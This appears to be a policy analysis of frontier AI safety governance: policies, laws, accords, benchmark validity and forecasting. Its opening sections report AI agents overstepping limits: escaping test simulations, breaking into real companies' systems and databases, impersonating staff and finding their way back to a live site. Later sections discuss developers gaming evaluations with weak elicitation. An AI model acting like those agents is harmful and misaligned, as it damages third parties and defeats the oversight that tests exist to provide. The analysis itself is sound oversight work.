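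Most runs stayed inside the simulation. In a few, the model attacked the real domain, found security flaws and reached a production database. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* puts the rate at fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found three break-ins, or about 1 in 47,000. At that rate, 100,000 runs would produce about two break-ins. Irregular typically runs thousands of simulations before each release, with results due in two or three days. It had trouble detecting the problem through monitoring because a hacking test is full of activity that looks like an attack. Anthropic later reported a fourth incident, also in a test built by the same contractor.

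Meta named Irregular in August and blamed a misconfiguration for letting its model onto the internet, according to CTV News. Irregular published its findings that month but did not give a total number of incidents, according to The Record. Google confirmed in September that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May. The model guessed a password in one case and used credentials it found in public repositories in the others, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that Google had not thought the incidents needed public disclosure because they had not harmed the companies.

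Irregular told the developers about the incidents in late July, but the public learned about them over seven weeks, as though they were separate. Constantin (2026) argues in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that they are mainly evidence of poor supplier management, because they all came from one faulty test. The faulty test explains why four competitors had the same problem at once, but it does not fully explain what the models did. Most runs with the same instructions never left the simulation, and Google says that Gemini stopped each time after realising that it had entered a real system. Developers still need to know why some runs went further than others.

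In the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's models escaped from the company's own isolated test through a previously unknown flaw, so a better contractor wouldn't have prevented it. But another outside tester besides Irregular has had trouble. Neely describes an October test in which Trajectory Labs gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents looked for answers on the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, and impersonated its staff. When Trajectory sent them to a copy of the site, they twice found their way back to the real one.

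Customers can protect themselves better through their contracts. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* proposes that a tester who discovers a faulty setup months later should be able to tell each customer whether their tests used that setup. To do that, the tester would have to record the version and settings of every run. Such a record would have helped Anthropic, which had to search its own logs.

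The companies that the models broke into had no contract with Irregular, so a better contract or a more accurate price for testing might not have protected them. Epoch AI has proposed that testers get consent before a test involves anyone else's systems, monitor the test while it runs, and report fully afterwards. Reporting matters because victims may not notice an intrusion, and two of the organisations that Anthropic reached had not done so until Anthropic told them.

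## Telling real adoption of evaluations and safety policies from adoption in name

Anyone can test a chatbot filter by sending it attacks and counting how many get through. Evaluations and frontier safety policies are harder to check because neither changes the model. They reduce risk only if a result makes the developer do something it would not otherwise have done, such as delay a release or pay for stronger safeguards. A company can publish a policy and run every test in it without changing what it does.

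The best-documented case is tying safeguards to capability thresholds. The full version also requires the developer to stop if a model crosses a threshold before the safeguards for it are ready. Over three years, companies and lawmakers adopted the tests and thresholds more readily than the duty to stop.

### From a proposal to a law

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of frontier AI safety policies in 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic published the first one that September. It paired levels of capability with sets of safeguards, defining the nearest levels in detail and leaving the later ones largely blank. According to the original wording, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause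 training of more powerful models" if safeguards fell behind.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish policies of their own, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. Four more companies joined later. By December 2025, 12 companies had published a policy. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) are a clear case of adoption in name, because they signed in Seoul but were not among the 12. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts grade nine developers, was still advising both to publish a policy.

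The twelve published policies also differ in what they include.

| Element | Policies that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 |
| Some form of accountability | 12 |
| A process for changing the policy | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests designed to draw out a model's full abilities | 7 |

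All twelve companies had plans for changing their policies, but only six (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft) set conditions for halting both development and deployment.

The thresholds differ in what they compare a model against, which is easy to miss. OpenAI asks whether a model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Meta asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Read literally, Meta's test could let a dangerous model through if a rival had already released an equally dangerous one, because attackers could use the rival's instead. OpenAI's test avoids this problem because its baseline is fixed.

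Lawmakers then made parts of the idea compulsory. The EU's July 2025 code of practice, which lets developers show that they comply with the AI Act, kept the thresholds and made them stricter. Companies that sign must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that their model hasn't reached, so they can't rely on a policy whose tiers their models have all passed. They may proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable, but they write the criteria themselves.

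California's SB 53 became law that September. It requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that covers, among other things, how they define and assess thresholds. It also requires quarterly reports on catastrophic risk, as Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research group GovAI. The duty to comply was a real addition, because a company that ignores its own framework now breaks the law. But the company still chooses the thresholds, and the law contains no general duty to pause.

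New York's RAISE Act was cut back more before it became law. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 banned large developers from releasing any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped that ban and followed California's approach. According to WXXI News' *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026), the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and developers had to register from November 2026. The Future of Life Institute lists Illinois' SB 315 with the California and New York laws as legislation that is in force or due to take effect.

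A law like California's requires companies to keep their promises but doesn't require those promises to be demanding. It may encourage companies to promise less, since a modest framework is easier to comply with. Anthropic now has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties, so that document, rather than the company's better-known policy, is the place to start for a reader who wants to know what a state could enforce.

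Some state AI rules have failed to pass or been weakened. Utah's HB 286 would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It cleared a House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a narrower law based on notices. The privacy group EPIC said this removed "many important safety and testing requirements" (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

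Congress could decide how much states may regulate AI developers. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July 2026, would bar states from imposing new requirements on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed letting more protective state laws stand. She had not released the full text by the end of that month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

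### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic released version 3.0 of its safety policy, which removed the commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The new version kept the existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic now recommends that the whole industry adopt security strong enough to stop governments from stealing models, but it no longer promises to do so alone.

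Anthropic also changed a threshold for automated AI research. Previously, if a model could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company would have had to explain in detail how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The threshold is now a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one, and the explanation is only an industry recommendation.

In return, Anthropic promised a report on the overall risk from its models every three to six months. It also publishes a list of safety goals and grades its own progress towards them. If a competitor has more effective safeguards, Anthropic has committed to making a significant effort to match them if the cost is comparable.

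Anthropic (2026) gives three main reasons for the change. First, its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them wasn't strong evidence that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Anthropic also says that governments have been slow to act, and that one company can't achieve some of the stronger safeguards alone. It cites a report by the research organisation RAND that describes the highest standard of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

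These reasons rest on the familiar argument that careful developers fall behind careless ones. In its announcement, Anthropic doesn't estimate how long a pause would last or how quickly rivals would catch up.

The pledge had already been conditional for some time. Williams and Freund point out that the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". A footnote in the second version contained a much broader exception, which let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent measures.

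Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He said the company had always been able to revise its commitments, but conceded that people could easily have thought they were binding. A critic replied in the post's LessWrong discussion that Anthropic employees had explicitly called them binding more than a dozen times. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers consider the change a broken commitment, and that some now regard any such pledge by an AI company as worthless.

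Karnofsky's defence and the critic's complaint are compatible, because staff can describe a policy as binding even when its footnotes allow exceptions. The written text is therefore a better guide than the staff's descriptions, and anyone who had read the escape clause could have seen that competition might lead the company to drop the pledge.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably. They argue that honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company won't follow, especially since the old escape clause gave Anthropic a reason to understate how much risk its models added. They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a costly and visible warning, while few people will notice a report in which the company calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies the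 release. That warning seems to be the main loss. Although the new reports may tell outsiders more, the old pledge specified what the company would do.

They also feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The Future of Life Institute found in July that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. But OpenAI had reserved the right to relax its safeguards in response to a less careful rival in April 2025, ten months before version 3.0, so the finding doesn't show that the others copied Anthropic. Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have since expressed support for a simultaneous, verifiable pause by developers in several countries, but none of them has promised to pause first.

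### What followed the White House accord

The voluntary accord that six companies signed in September 2026 keeps even less of the original idea. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers: each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and make a board committee responsible for ensuring that problems are fixed. None of these layers sets a capability level at which a company must stop or specifies which safeguards it must add.

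The outside auditor is the most promising part, but the accord doesn't create a common auditor or specify a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that it doesn't define who is qualified to audit or what counts as independent. An evaluator could therefore agree to a narrow scope, or assess controls it had helped design, and still give the developer a favourable report. Desai runs a company that sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter requirements, but she is right that two developers could meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality.

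On the day the accord was signed, Gold and Talcott (2026) reported in *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* that its enforcement was in doubt. President Trump called the accord morally binding. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, its text says it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

The administration has taken some steps since then. Its AI task force adopted a charter in October, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. On 3 December the task force and the companies set the first official deadlines, which Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes as applying to four central goals of the accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the details:

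- By 31 December 2026, each company should form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place.
- By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum standards for those controls, and will "aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance.

All of these deadlines were still in the future when the companies agreed to them, so it was too early to say whether the accord had changed anything. Hiring an auditor on time will be weak evidence of change. Better evidence would be what the auditor could examine, whether it could publish unfavorable findings, and what the company did in response.

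### How a test changes when something depends on it

Researchers who use an evaluation only as a warning have good reason to push the model as hard as they can, because they want to find danger. But once a high score can delay a release or trigger expensive safeguards, the developer benefits from a low score. Anthropic argued that its own old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold.

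A developer can get a low score without falsifying anything if it gives the model few attempts, poor instructions or no tools. That makes it worrying that only seven of the twelve policies include a plan for drawing out a model's full abilities. OpenAI ran a much more convincing test when it deliberately retrained its own open model to be harmful. Researchers should check how hard the testers tried before looking at a reassuring score.

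When a high score on an evaluation counts as good, developers may optimize for the score itself. For example, a developer might train a model on questions that closely resemble a safety benchmark, which could raise the score without improving how the model treats real users.

Companies can also use a measure of danger to promote their models. Cybench is a set of 40 hacking challenges that researchers designed to measure the abilities and risks of language models, and Anthropic has used it in safety testing. Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) used the same benchmark to promote Claude Sonnet 4.5 to security teams, and reported that the success rate of the company's models had doubled in six months. This is not dishonest, because defenders need to find flaws before they can fix them. But a company that advertises a score has a commercial reason to raise it, even if its safety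 staff would see the increase as a warning.

### Checking whether a safety benchmark measures safety

Some benchmarks reward general ability even though their names suggest they measure safety. In the 2024 study *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues tested for this by collecting dozens of models' scores on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They combined these into a single capability score for each model using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of tests that captures the most variation between models. They then calculated how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched the capability ranking.

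Scores on several well-known benchmarks, including MT-Bench, ETHICS and TruthfulQA, mostly tracked capability. MT-Bench rates how well chatbots answer requests, ETHICS tests whether a model recognises common moral judgments, and TruthfulQA has questions about popular misconceptions. A developer could therefore improve its results on all three just by training a larger model.

Benchmarks for bias and resistance to jailbreaks tracked capability much less closely. On a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models did worse from a safety point of view because they knew more. Whether calibration tracked capability depended on how it was measured. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 80 per cent of the time when it claims to be 80 per cent confident. The Brier score, a common measure, tracked capability closely because it also rewards getting more answers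 right, but a measure that isolates the gap between confidence and accuracy did not track it closely.

A benchmark that correlates strongly with capability can still be useful, because a more capable model may truly be safer in the respect that the benchmark measures. But a rising score is poor evidence that the developer did any safety work. Later research found that safety can sometimes be measured separately from capability. The MASK benchmark, which Ren and others released in 2025, tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs when it has a reason to lie. Larger models had more accurate beliefs but were no more honest.

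A reader can repeat the check on a new benchmark as follows:

1. Collect scores for at least 20 models from several developers, on the new benchmark and on several general tests.
2. Convert each general test to a common scale, by subtracting the average score and dividing by the standard deviation, then average the tests for each model. This is simpler than Ren and colleagues' method but should give a similar ranking if the general tests largely agree.
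3. Rank the models by capability and by the new benchmark, with higher ranks for safer scores.
4. Calculate the Spearman correlation, 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models.

The result is 1 if the rankings are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The formula assumes that no two models tie. Here is an invented example with six models.

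| Model | Capability score | Truthfulness quiz | Jailbreak resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 35 | 60 |
| B | 42 | 40 | 35 |
| C | 51 | 55 | 72 |
| D | 60 | 52 | 48 |
| E | 72 | 70 | 66 |
| F | 81 | 78 | 55 |

On the quiz, only C and D are out of order, each by one place. The squared differences in rank add up to 2, so the correlation is 1 − 12/210, or 0.94. For jailbreak resistance, the squared differences add up to 32, so the correlation is 0.09. We therefore learn little from the quiz that we didn't already know from the capability scores.

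Six models are too few for a reliable check, because two unrelated rankings of six models would have a correlation stronger than 0.45, positive or negative, about a third of the time. A low correlation also doesn't prove that a benchmark measures safety, since random scores would produce one too. The reader still has to read the benchmark's questions and check whether repeated runs give similar results.

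To judge a particular developer, it is more useful to compare its model with others of similar capability. In the example, C did better than D on the quiz despite being less capable. That might be the result of safety work or of training on similar questions.

Even a good benchmark measures only the model, not how the company manages risk. The Future of Life Institute's experts noted that Alibaba Cloud did better than they expected on safety benchmarks, but they gave it an F for risk assessment, which covers how a company tests for dangerous abilities and whether outsiders can check the results.

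### Signs of real adoption

Three signs distinguish real adoption of an evaluation or policy from adoption in name: the developer made a different decision because of it, the developer gave something up to follow it, and outsiders could check. The decision matters most, because companies can spend a lot on testing that never affects a release. Each sign is more convincing if the developer had something to lose.

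Anthropic clearly shows the first two signs. Its policy led it to apply stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 and to develop its safety classifiers. The classifiers at first made a model almost a quarter more expensive to run, but the company describes the cost of the whole set of safeguards as reasonable. When it expected later safeguards to be much more expensive or impossible, it changed the policy. This record suggests that Anthropic will pay moderate costs for safety, but not that it will stop.

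The Future of Life Institute cites Anthropic's Mythos, a model that found thousands of unknown software flaws, as an example of a system its developer judged too consequential to release without robust restrictions. Anthropic released a successor with safeguards to the public in June. The thresholds in version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy can't explain the decision to restrict Mythos, because that version had removed the policy's references to cyber operations in February, as Williams and Freund report. A company can show restraint without a rule that requires it, but outsiders then have much less basis for predicting when it will do so again.

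The evidence of outside checking is weaker. Every year, a third party reviews whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures. Outside experts must review a risk report only if the model is extremely capable and the company has removed significant parts of the public version. In February, Anthropic said that no current model met the conditions for such a review, although the company was already running trials. The Index's experts gave Anthropic's safety framework a B−, one of the highest grades in that category, and advised the company to restore the pledge to pause.

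xAI's policy looks stronger on paper in one respect, because it relies more on numerical thresholds than most. The Index's experts recommend measurable thresholds to several other companies. However, the policy describes thresholds and procedures that xAI "may utilize", which leaves it free not to. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts xAI among the companies with conditions for halting deployment. The Index's experts nevertheless found no procedure connecting a crossed threshold to a decision about release, and called the thresholds effectively non-binding. They also found no evidence of a meaningful safety team, which suggests that xAI has paid little to follow its policy. xAI didn't answer the Institute's survey this time, so outsiders had less to check. It received a D for its safety framework and an F overall.

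These grades warrant some caution because the Institute relies mainly on public information and acknowledges that it can't easily distinguish poor safety practices from poor disclosure. It also gives companies credit for answering its survey and for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe, although these are only two of its 37 indicators. A company might have better internal procedures than its grade suggests. It could show this by naming a release it delayed, explaining which test result caused the delay and letting an outsider see the records.

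## Mapping stakeholders and forecasting where a technique will go

Researchers who have just developed a safety technique have no record of adoption to examine, but they can still forecast where it might go. They start with a map of the stakeholders who might use it and a set of comparison cases. They then write out two or three routes by which it could reach those stakeholders as chains of events, turn the events into questions with dates, assign probabilities, and decide when to review them.

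Suppose a university group has invented an activation probe that detects requests for help with biological weapons and adds almost nothing to the cost of running a model. The group hasn't published it yet. Google and Anthropic already use such probes, so the group hopes a third large developer will adopt the method.

### Drawing the map

A stakeholder map is a table of the actors who could use or block a technique. For the probe, it might look like this:

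| Actor | What it gains | What adoption costs it | Access | Who can stop it | Would outsiders notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer without probes | fewer dangerous answers | engineers' time, some false refusals | its own models' activations | its managers and customers | only if it publishes |
| Chatbot provider under a legal content mandate | cheaper, more precise compliance | the same, plus labelled examples of forbidden speech | its own models' activations | few people at home, perhaps foreign customers | they would see refusals but not the cause |
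| Regulator that enforces the mandate | firmer control over chatbots | little, because providers pay | none, but it can give providers orders | independent courts, if there are any | partly, through published rules |
| Security vendor | a new product | development and sales | open models only | its customers | they would see the advertising but not the quality |
| Chatbot users | protection from some attacks | wrongly refused requests | none | they can only leave | they see their own refusals |

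The regulator and the provider need separate rows because the regulator has the motive but depends on the provider for access. Ball and Hackemann point out that states usually can't develop models themselves and have to work through companies. A government with a large market can also pressure foreign firms, as when Google and other technology companies censored their products and search results to do business in China.

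Managers have long used a simpler map, the power and interest grid, which is usually credited to Aubrey Mendelow. It sorts people by how much they can affect a project and how much they care about it. The standard advice is to work closely with people who score high on both and to keep powerful but indifferent people satisfied. The grid is a useful reminder that an actor with a strong motive may be unable to act. But it is meant to help a project succeed, so it encourages managers to spend little effort on people without power. The last two columns of the stakeholder map are there to account for these people. Here they include users of a censored chatbot, who may not know they have something to object to.

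Another column could list what each actor could do to prevent harm. *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI* (2025) uses scenarios about generative AI in the news to identify possible remedies, and pairs each with an actor who could carry it out. Researchers shouldn't count on a remedy that no actor on the map could carry out.

### Choosing comparison cases

Everett Rogers's *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962) helps identify which earlier techniques resemble the new one. Rogers argued that people adopt an innovation faster if it is clearly better than what they have, fits their existing practices, is simple, can be tried on a small scale, and has results that others can see. The probe is inexpensive and easy to try, since a developer can run it on real traffic before letting it block anything. It fits existing practices less well, because a developer has to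 train a new probe for each model. Other companies can also see almost nothing of its results, so they are unlikely to copy it unless someone publishes figures.

Researchers can then use reference-class forecasting, in which they first look up how similar projects turned out and then adjust for the special features of the new case. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky observed that people who plan a project tend to imagine its steps and neglect the outcomes of similar projects. Bent Flyvbjerg developed reference-class forecasting into a procedure for estimating the cost of railways, roads and bridges.

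Nobody keeps a comparable database of safety techniques, so the group has to rely on a few cases. Other developers had similar policy-reading filters within about a year of OpenAI's, but OpenAI's text watermark stalled, partly because customers disliked it. The probe is more like the filter than the watermark, because most customers would never know it was there. The best comparison for adoption by a provider under a mandate is the 2025 campaign in which several Chinese companies made their political filters more accurate.

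These cases are biased towards success, because techniques that nobody adopted are hard to remember. A fairer method would be to count how many of the safety techniques presented at one conference three or four years ago are now in commercial use.

### Writing the routes

Scenario planning grew out of Herman Kahn's work at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s. Shell's planners made it famous in the early 1970s by considering a sharp rise in oil prices before one happened. Planners describe several futures and explain how each could come about, which guards against treating the most comfortable one as the only one. Traditional scenarios usually have no probabilities, so planners can't judge from them how much attention each deserves.

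Safety engineers write scenarios in a stricter form. According to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), a good scenario specifies the initiating event and the conditions required for it, lists the later events in causal order, identifies where safeguards could fail, and ends with a specific harm. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) has assessors consider harms from a system that fails and from one that performs exceptionally well. This matters for safety techniques because a censor benefits most from a probe that works.

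The group might write three routes for its probe:

- Intended use: a third large developer adopts the probe, it catches requests that other safeguards miss, and fewer people get help with weapons.
- Repurposing: a third large developer adopts the probe, which makes it a standard tool with good software. A provider under a legal content mandate then adopts it and trains it to flag political speech.
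- Adoption in name: a vendor trains a version on short prompts and sells it as full protection, and its customers don't discover that it misses attacks hidden in long documents.

Software can suggest routes that the group has overlooked. *RiskLens* (2026) describes several such tools, including AHA!, which uses language models to generate examples of harm to particular groups of people, and Farsight, which finds reports of past incidents relevant to what a designer is building.

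In *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026), a language model writes a story about harm from generative AI in the news media, then rewrites it as if a particular law were in force, such as a duty on publishers to help readers identify AI-written articles. The group could do the same with its repurposing route and a proposed safeguard. If the second story described less harm, that would be a reason to investigate the safeguard, but not evidence that it works, because the same model invented both outcomes.

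### Turning events into questions

A route is too vague to forecast until each event has a date and a rule for deciding whether it happened. The repurposing route needs three questions, and the second and third each assume that the event in the previous question has happened.

| Question | What counts as yes |
|---|---|
| Will a third large developer use activation probes on a public model by the end of 2027? | a model card, paper or official post from a company on a list fixed in advance |
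| If so, will a provider under a legal content mandate use them by the end of 2028? | the provider's own documents, a regulatory filing or a reliable leak |
| If so, will there be public evidence by the end of 2029 that the provider uses one against lawful political speech? | published or leaked training categories, or tests together with confirmation that a probe was responsible |

The word "lawful" in the last question needs a definition. If it meant lawful in the provider's own country, a government could make the answer "no" by banning the speech. The group should use an outside standard, such as the protection of political expression in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights.

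Questions can also fail because of unexpected events. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey of forecasts for 2025 that asked whether OpenAI would raise its own rating of how dangerously persuasive its models were. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025, so the question had no answer. A question about what several companies do is less likely to fail this way than one about a single company's categories.

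Respondents can also misread complicated questions. titotal argues in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that this probably happened with a long question about AI progress in a large expert survey. The organisers clarified the wording but maintained that the main findings were unaffected.

It also helps to ask only questions whose answers would change the forecast. To find such questions, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, had experts build networks of questions linked to a final one, whether AI would reduce the human population below 5,000 before 2100. According to Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), 21 AI experts took part, and the organisers chose four nearer-term events as the most informative indicators. Forecasters could then estimate the probability of the final outcome twice for each indicator, once assuming the event happened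 and once assuming it didn't. If the two estimates are the same, there is no reason to track that indicator.

### A worked chain

The group now assigns probabilities. All the figures here are illustrative. It gives a 0.6 chance that a third large developer adopts probes. If that happens, it gives a 0.5 chance that a provider under a content mandate does too, and if that happens, a 0.4 chance of public evidence that the provider uses its probe on lawful political speech. The chance of the whole chain is

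0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.12

The group should check each probability against a base rate. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that about 30 per cent of yes-or-no questions on the forecasting site Metaculus resolve as yes. A probability of 0.6 is twice that, so it needs a specific justification. In this case, the probe needs few resources and two competitors already have something similar.

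The group should estimate the chain again for each action it could take, such as publishing its paper without the code to make adoption harder. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted under the researchers' direction, argues that forecasts should address such choices. Knowing that an event has a 20 per cent chance doesn't tell a decision-maker whether a particular action would change that chance.

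| Action | Third developer adopts | Provider under mandate adopts | Evidence of political use | Whole harmful chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.12 |
| Withhold the code | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.10 |
| Deter providers under mandates | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.096 |
| Deter political use | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.09 |

Withholding the code reduces by a sixth the probability of both the harmful chain (from 0.12 to 0.10) and the intended adoption (from 0.6 to 0.5), because both begin with the third developer. Only actions that affect the later events can reduce the harmful use without reducing the intended adoption.

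Withholding looks worse if the provider doesn't need the third developer's example. Google has already published its probe designs, so suppose there is a 0.05 chance of the same harmful outcome even if no third developer adopts the method. The total chance of harm is then 0.14 with the code and 0.125 without it. Withholding prevents only about a ninth of the harm but still loses a sixth of the benefit. Withholding would look better if the mandated provider needed the code much more than the large developer did, which the group could investigate.

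Another problem is that the last event in the chain combines misuse with its discovery. Suppose the 0.4 consists of a 0.5 chance that the provider uses the probe on political speech and a 0.8 chance that the public finds out. The chance of misuse is then 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15. If greater secrecy cut the chance of discovery to 0.2, the chance of the whole chain would drop to 0.03, even though censorship was just as likely. The group needs public evidence to settle its question, but it should judge its options by the chance of misuse.

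On these figures, a third developer's adoption leads to misuse along this route a quarter of the time (0.5 × 0.5). Withholding the code therefore makes sense only if the misuse would do more than four times as much harm as the intended adoption does good. The 0.6 doesn't affect this comparison because it multiplies both sides.

The group shouldn't give the final figure of 0.12 much weight. If each of the three original probabilities were 0.1 higher, the chain's probability would be 0.21, and if each were 0.1 lower, it would be 0.06. The figure also excludes other ways the probe could do harm, such as the vendor's misleading product. The comparison between actions is more reliable than the figure, because a mistake in one probability often affects every option in the same way.

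### Setting dates for review

Sarma and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which observable events should make planners reconsider. The group might choose a new content mandate in another country, the release of free software that makes probes easy to train, or an announcement by a third large developer. If that developer adopts the probe, the first probability becomes 1 and the chance of the harmful chain rises from 0.12 to 0.20, so news of the technique's success is a reason to look for misuse.

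The group also needs fixed dates for reviewing the forecast, since no single event may be dramatic enough to prompt a review. Twice a year would be reasonable for a technique that is spreading. The group should also review the forecast before any step it can't undo, above all before releasing code or a trained model.

### How well researchers anticipate harm

Few researchers do anything this thorough. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, required every paper to discuss its possible effects on society, both good and bad. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) analysed the statements in all 1,898 accepted papers. The average statement was 169 words long. About 10 per cent of all papers, and 25 per cent of theory papers, effectively opted out, for instance by stating that the requirement didn't apply.

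Words related to "positive" appeared 4.6 times per statement on average, and words related to "negative" 3.6 times. Ashurst and colleagues call this a crude measure, but *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021), a close reading of a sample of 300 statements, also found that some researchers left out negative effects or denied there were any. The word "malicious" appeared 113 times in total, so at most 6 per cent of the statements contained it. Deliberate misuse doesn't seem to have been a common concern, though some researchers will have described it in other words.

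The requirement gave authors little reason to try harder. In a separate survey that Ashurst and colleagues cite, the vast majority of authors had spent less than two hours on their statement, and only 16 per cent had asked anyone outside for help. One exception was the GPT-3 paper, which had a statement of more than 4,000 words and included authors whose main contribution was this analysis. NeurIPS replaced the statements with a checklist the next year, so nobody learned whether they would have improved with practice. Ball and Hackemann note that ICML, another leading conference, still lets authors use a stock sentence when the ethical effects of their work are well established.

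Interviews help explain why the statements were so thin. Do, Pang and colleagues (2023) spoke to 20 computer scientists at North American universities for *That's important, but*, nine of whom worked mainly in AI or related areas. All 20 thought researchers should consider unintended consequences, and 18 had already experienced some from their own work. None looked for them proactively. Some relied on university ethics boards, although American rules prevent those boards from considering effects on society at large. Junior researchers relied on their advisers, while several professors assumed students had learned what they needed in ethics courses.

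Structured methods seem to help people think of more ideas. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (2025), a systematic review, identified ten works that used scenarios mainly to anticipate threats. One participant, who had tried many AI ethics tools, asked why the team had never thought this way before. This is good evidence that scenarios produce new ideas, but it gives little evidence of how many are correct. The ten works were also written before all the harms of the technologies they studied had appeared.

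### What forecasting panels got right and wrong

Forecasting panels provide better evidence about accuracy, because someone eventually checks their answers. In a 2022 tournament, 169 people made predictions. Some were experts in particular fields, and others were superforecasters, generalists with excellent records in earlier contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the first 38 questions with known answers. On the four about AI performance, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and the experts had given them 24.6 per cent.

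Later experts made the same mistake. In a late 2025 survey, the median expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 14 per cent of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that an OpenAI model reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. The model had solved only five problems out of 15, so the result is less dramatic than it sounds.

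Forecasters can also expect too much, as the 2022 panel did when it predicted how much carbon dioxide machines would be capturing from the air by 2024. The experts' median forecast was 0.6 million tonnes a year, and the real figure was 0.01 million. A group forecasting the spread of its own technique therefore can't correct for bias just by raising every estimate.

Epoch AI's account of the 2025 survey is more relevant to adoption, because it covers revenue and public opinion as well as benchmark scores. The 421 forecasters were close on most of the benchmarks. But they expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of the year, and it was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2 per cent of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6 per cent did. A forecaster who relies on public outrage to discourage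 misuse could easily overestimate public concern in the same way.

Some of them also expected AI developers to avoid reporting high scores on Cybench, the set of hacking challenges, because the scores might attract scrutiny, but Anthropic advertised its scores.

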